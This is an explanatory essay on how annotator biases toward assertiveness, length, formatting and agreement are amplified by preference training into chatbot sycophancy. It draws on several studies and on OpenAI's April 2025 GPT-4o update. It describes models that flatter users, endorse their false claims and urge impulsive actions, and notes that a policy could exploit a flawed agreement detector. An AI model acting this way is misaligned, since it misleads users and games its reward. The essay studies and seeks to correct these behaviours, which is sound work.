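Finding an error that most annotators share requires a standard independent of their labels. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer in a cautious or an assertive tone, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

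Agreement among annotators did little to reveal this. In another part of the study, crowdworkers judging factual errors had an agreement score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect, and Hosking and colleagues call that good. Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though the researchers could not tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or better answers just seemed more assertive. They acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

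Annotators may also favour answers that agree with the user, a tendency called sycophancy when a chatbot learns it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF by 23 features, then predicted annotators' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

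They then wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and gave crowdworkers two answers to each, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, which suggests that their errors came more from difficulty telling truth from falsehood than from a wish to be flattered.

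Those experiments used models that are now old. A more recent study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates justified agreement with a user from misleading agreement. It used an AI grader on three datasets of human choices to score how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The last column below is derived from the others.

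| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Wins for the more agreeable answer, when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference was harmless. When users made valid factual claims, the share of chosen answers that agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did exceeded the share that agreed less by 14 to 15 points in the first two datasets and by 4 in the third. When users were wrong on moral or interpersonal matters, this margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public on an open website, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues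 suggest that the setting affects what people reward, but the prompts and answers also differed between datasets.

The preference for length is larger. In the MultiPref dataset, Ferrara and colleagues counted an answer as long if it had at least one and a half times as many words as the other answer. Long answers won with log-odds of 0.99, or 73% of the time. Answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, had almost the same advantage. These figures include cases where the longer answer deserved to win, so they overstate the bias by an unknown amount.

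### How training enlarges a small bias

Even a slight lean can matter a great deal after training. If two kinds of answer are equally good, annotators without a bias would choose each 50% of the time. If a bias raises one of them to 53%, the logistic model turns that into a reward gap of ln(53/47), or 0.12. Training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model:

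| Penalty weight, τ | Odds multiplied by | Share of favoured answers, from 50% | Share of favoured answers, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% | 55% |

When τ is 1, the chatbot reproduces the annotators' preference at the same strength. Lowering τ to 0.1 amplifies it, so a preference that would have reversed if 3 in 100 annotators had switched sides shows up in three out of four of the chatbot's answers.

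Ferrara and colleagues observed such growth in an experiment with planted biases. They signed each answer in a public dataset with a first name that earlier studies had associated with women or men and with black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators, most of them biased towards certain names, then voted. The starting model signed with each group of names about equally often. After DPO, a model with 0.5 billion parameters put a probability of 0.96 on names associated with women and 0.99 on names associated with black people, the names the annotators had favoured.

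DPO on the preferences of MultiPref's real annotators lengthened the same model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It hardly changed the share of answers with Markdown, even though the annotators had favoured Markdown as strongly as length and the policy had learned to score formatted answers higher. The exponential formula gives the exact solution to the training problem, but actual training may move far towards that solution for one attribute and barely at all for another.

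### When training increases agreement with false claims

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same mathematics to prompts in which the user states something false. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, while the rest correct the mistake. After training, the share is:

new share = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/τ) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the corrections. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. A model that almost never endorses the falsehood changes little, because tripling a share of 0.1% gives only 0.3%.

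When training is weak (τ is large), the condition for agreement to rise is simply that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues relate this difference to the annotators' labels. For every pair of one agreeing answer and one correction, they convert the rate at which annotators prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds. They then average the log-odds, weighting each pair by how often the starting model would produce it. If the logistic model is right, this average equals the difference in average reward, so agreement rises under weak training whenever the average is positive.

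Agreement can win most comparisons and still fail this condition. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so obviously wrong that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.09, so very weak training makes agreement slightly rarer.

Stronger training reverses this. With τ at 1, agreement in the same example rises from 50% to 57%, and with τ at 0.1 it reaches 98%. Training eliminates the obviously wrong answers and leaves the ones annotators liked better than corrections. Shapira and colleagues also show an opposite case, in which a few outstanding corrections come to dominate as training gets stronger. A developer who checked only average rewards would predict the wrong direction in both cases.

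The condition can fail even under weak training if the logistic model is misspecified. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. In it, b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% and c beats b 64%, so these preferences form a cycle. The log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 on average, mostly because b almost always beats d. But no set of rewards can reproduce the cycle, and the best logistic fit gives the agreeing answers an average reward 0.07 lower than the corrections.

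A further theorem limits how far this can go. If all the true and fitted rates lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fit is wrong by ε on average, then:

gap in average reward ≥ average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If rates are between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the last term is 0.22. An average above 0.22 guarantees that the reward favours agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. For each of a large set of prompts containing such a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them with three public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. When the highest-scoring answer was picked from a larger number of answers, agreement became more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. The researchers used different instructions to generate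 the agreeing answers and the corrections, so differences in tone may explain part of the gap in scores.

Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results with the reward model used to train Claude 2. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two forms of sycophancy, but some forms increased during reinforcement learning. The language model was already sycophantic before that stage, so human comparisons cannot be the only cause.

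### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known public case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The release finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

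The update combined several changes, including changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

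A made-up example shows how this could happen without any signal becoming more biased. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 0.50 higher. With weights of 0.7 for the main signal and 0.3 for user feedback, the honest answer leads by 0.06. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training with a small penalty would widen that lead.

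OpenAI's checks before release also failed to identify the model's sycophancy. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. User approval was unlikely to reveal that the model was too eager to please them.

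The episode is weaker evidence that thumbs-up data was a cause. OpenAI changed several things at once and withdrew them together, and its account includes no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which describes a weighting problem more than a fault in any one source. Thumbs ratings also differ from paid comparisons because the rater is usually the person whose opinion the answer has just praised or questioned.

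Shapira and colleagues conjecture that when people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, those who hold a false belief will tend to favour the answer that repeats it. Separate annotators would share the belief less often. The large margin for wrong moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this idea, but nobody has yet tested it by having both groups judge the same answers.

### What each remedy needs to know

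A shared error cannot be detected from the labels alone, so correcting it requires outside information. Methods for handling disagreement don't add any. Ferrara and colleagues tried one that gives more weight to badly served groups, but it removed only 4–18% of the planted bias towards names because most of the groups shared that bias. Chidambaram's EM-DPO, which looks for hidden types of annotator, barely changed the bias towards women's names.

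Their own method, bias-adjusted DPO, needs the developer to name the attribute. It adds the annotator's bias to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(u + b_k·(d_w − d_l))

Here u is the reward gap implied by the policy, as in ordinary DPO, and d_w and d_l show whether the winning and losing answers have the attribute. Suppose b_k is 0.99 and the policy so far treats two answers as equal. A win for the long answer then moves the policy toward it with a weight of 0.27, while a win for the short answer moves the policy the other way with a weight of 0.73. If long answers win 73% of the time, these updates cancel and the policy does not learn to write longer answers.

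The method estimates the biases b_k during training, starting from zero. The labels don't determine the average bias, so the outcome depends on where training starts. By default, the policy stays near the starting model's rate of long answers, but a developer can set a different target rate. On the planted names, the method removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO had caused. A single bias for all annotators worked as well as separate ones. The theory predicts this because individual deviations from the average don't affect the policy.

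On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues compared it with two methods designed specifically for length, R-DPO and SamPO. These results are for the smaller of their two main models:

| Method | Average length in tokens | DPO's added length removed | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 385 | – | 0.13 |
| Bias-adjusted DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 45% | 0.02 |
| Bias-adjusted DPO, separate biases | 335 | 51% | 0.00 |
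| R-DPO | 311 | 77% | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 0.09 |

The accuracy gap is the policy's accuracy at predicting annotators' choices when the two answers differ in length, minus its accuracy when they do not. If annotators are biased by length, a learner that ignores length should predict their choices less well on pairs that differ in length. For example, with a bias of 1 and a true reward gap of 1.10 that is equally likely to favour the longer or the shorter answer, an unbiased learner would be right 71% of the time on those pairs and 75% on the others, a gap of −0.04. Ferrara and colleagues treat zero as the goal and read R-DPO's negative gap as a new bias towards short answers, but it may instead reflect the annotators' bias.

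Correcting for one named attribute does not correct the others, and can make them worse. At its published strength, R-DPO, which corrects for length, cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share of answers with Markdown from 58% in the starting model to 70%.

Shapira and colleagues' correction for sycophancy needs two pieces of information, which are whether the user's claim is false and whether the answer agrees with it. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of each agreeing answer:

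penalty = τ × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

When the two kinds of answer differ only by a reward gap of 0.12, the penalty is 0.12. The paper proves that, among policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the starting model did, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary training. That policy therefore keeps whatever sycophancy the starting model had. The paper does not test the penalty, but it cites a 2024 study in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. It also warns that a policy could learn to exploit errors in the program that detects agreement.

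A set of trusted labels can correct leanings that nobody has named. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine a few human labels with a large number of cheap AI ones. The AI also labels the human-labelled pairs, which shows how it tends to differ from people, and training subtracts a share, a, of that difference. When AI labels are plentiful, the best share is:

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

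B measures the AI's bias, n is the number of human labels in each training batch, and S is the part of the variation in those labels' effect on training that the AI labels cannot predict. If B² is a hundredth of S, the best share of the correction to apply is 50% with 100 human labels and 90% with 900. Applying the full correction with only a few human labels would replace the AI's bias with sampling error.

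With human labels on 5% of the pairs and a small reward model labelling the rest, the method correctly predicted 76% of held-out human choices. Training on the human labels alone gave 66%, and mixing human and AI labels without correction gave 71%. Some of the gain may not depend on how well the AI labeller matches human judgement, because the method still reached 71% with one that agreed with people only half the time.

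Frankel and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth. If the people who supplied them prefer padded responses, the method will carry that preference into the AI labels. The small set of human labels therefore has to come from people who don't share the error, such as specialists with time to check facts. Detecting a slight preference also takes many labels. On pairs that differ only in length, about 20 comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish choosing the longer response 73% of the time from choosing it 50% of the time, but distinguishing 53% from 50% would take about 1,100. Training can turn even that smaller preference into a strong tendency in the AI system.

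Experts can check for errors without a list of suspected attributes, which is how OpenAI's testers noticed something odd that its measurements had missed. But expert checks are slow, and experts can share errors with everyone else. Replacing annotators with AI judges does not guarantee that such errors will be avoided either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against judges told to stress values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than a model trained against judges told to play those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and when values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

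### When a liking for length or warmth is an error

Hosking's crowdworkers made errors by their own standards, because they were looking for false statements and missed them. A preference for length is harder to classify, because different reasons can produce the same label. An annotator may pick the longer answer about bread because its extra paragraph explains how to test the yeast, or because a long answer seems to come from someone knowledgeable.

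Changing one attribute at a time can separate some of these cases. A developer could rewrite answer A, the accurate diagnosis, in the friendly tone of answer B. If annotators prefer the friendly version of A to the plain one, they value warmth. If they also prefer it to B, they don't want warmth at the expense of accuracy, and they chose B over the plain A because neither answer offered both. To test length, the developer could add a paragraph that repeats earlier content and ask annotators to mark any part of the answer that was new to them before they choose. Those who still choose the longer version like length itself.

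Keeping warmth in the reward may still reduce accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite 2026 work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Annotators who want a friendly tone have not asked for these effects and may not see them in the pair of responses they are comparing.

People's judgements can also change over time. After withdrawing the 2025 update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Someone who enjoys praise for a business plan may regret it once the plan fails, and there is then a better case for treating the later judgement as their preference. Another person may remain glad of a long, reassuring answer about an illness, and a developer who treated the reassurance as a bias and removed it would be overruling that person.

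Ferrara and colleagues say that deciding which attributes count as bias is a normative choice in which the people affected should take part. Using their method's default setting is also such a choice, since it treats the starting model's habits as correct. In the MultiPref experiment, the starting model had been trained on the answers that most annotators chose, so it may already have learned some of their preference for longer answers.
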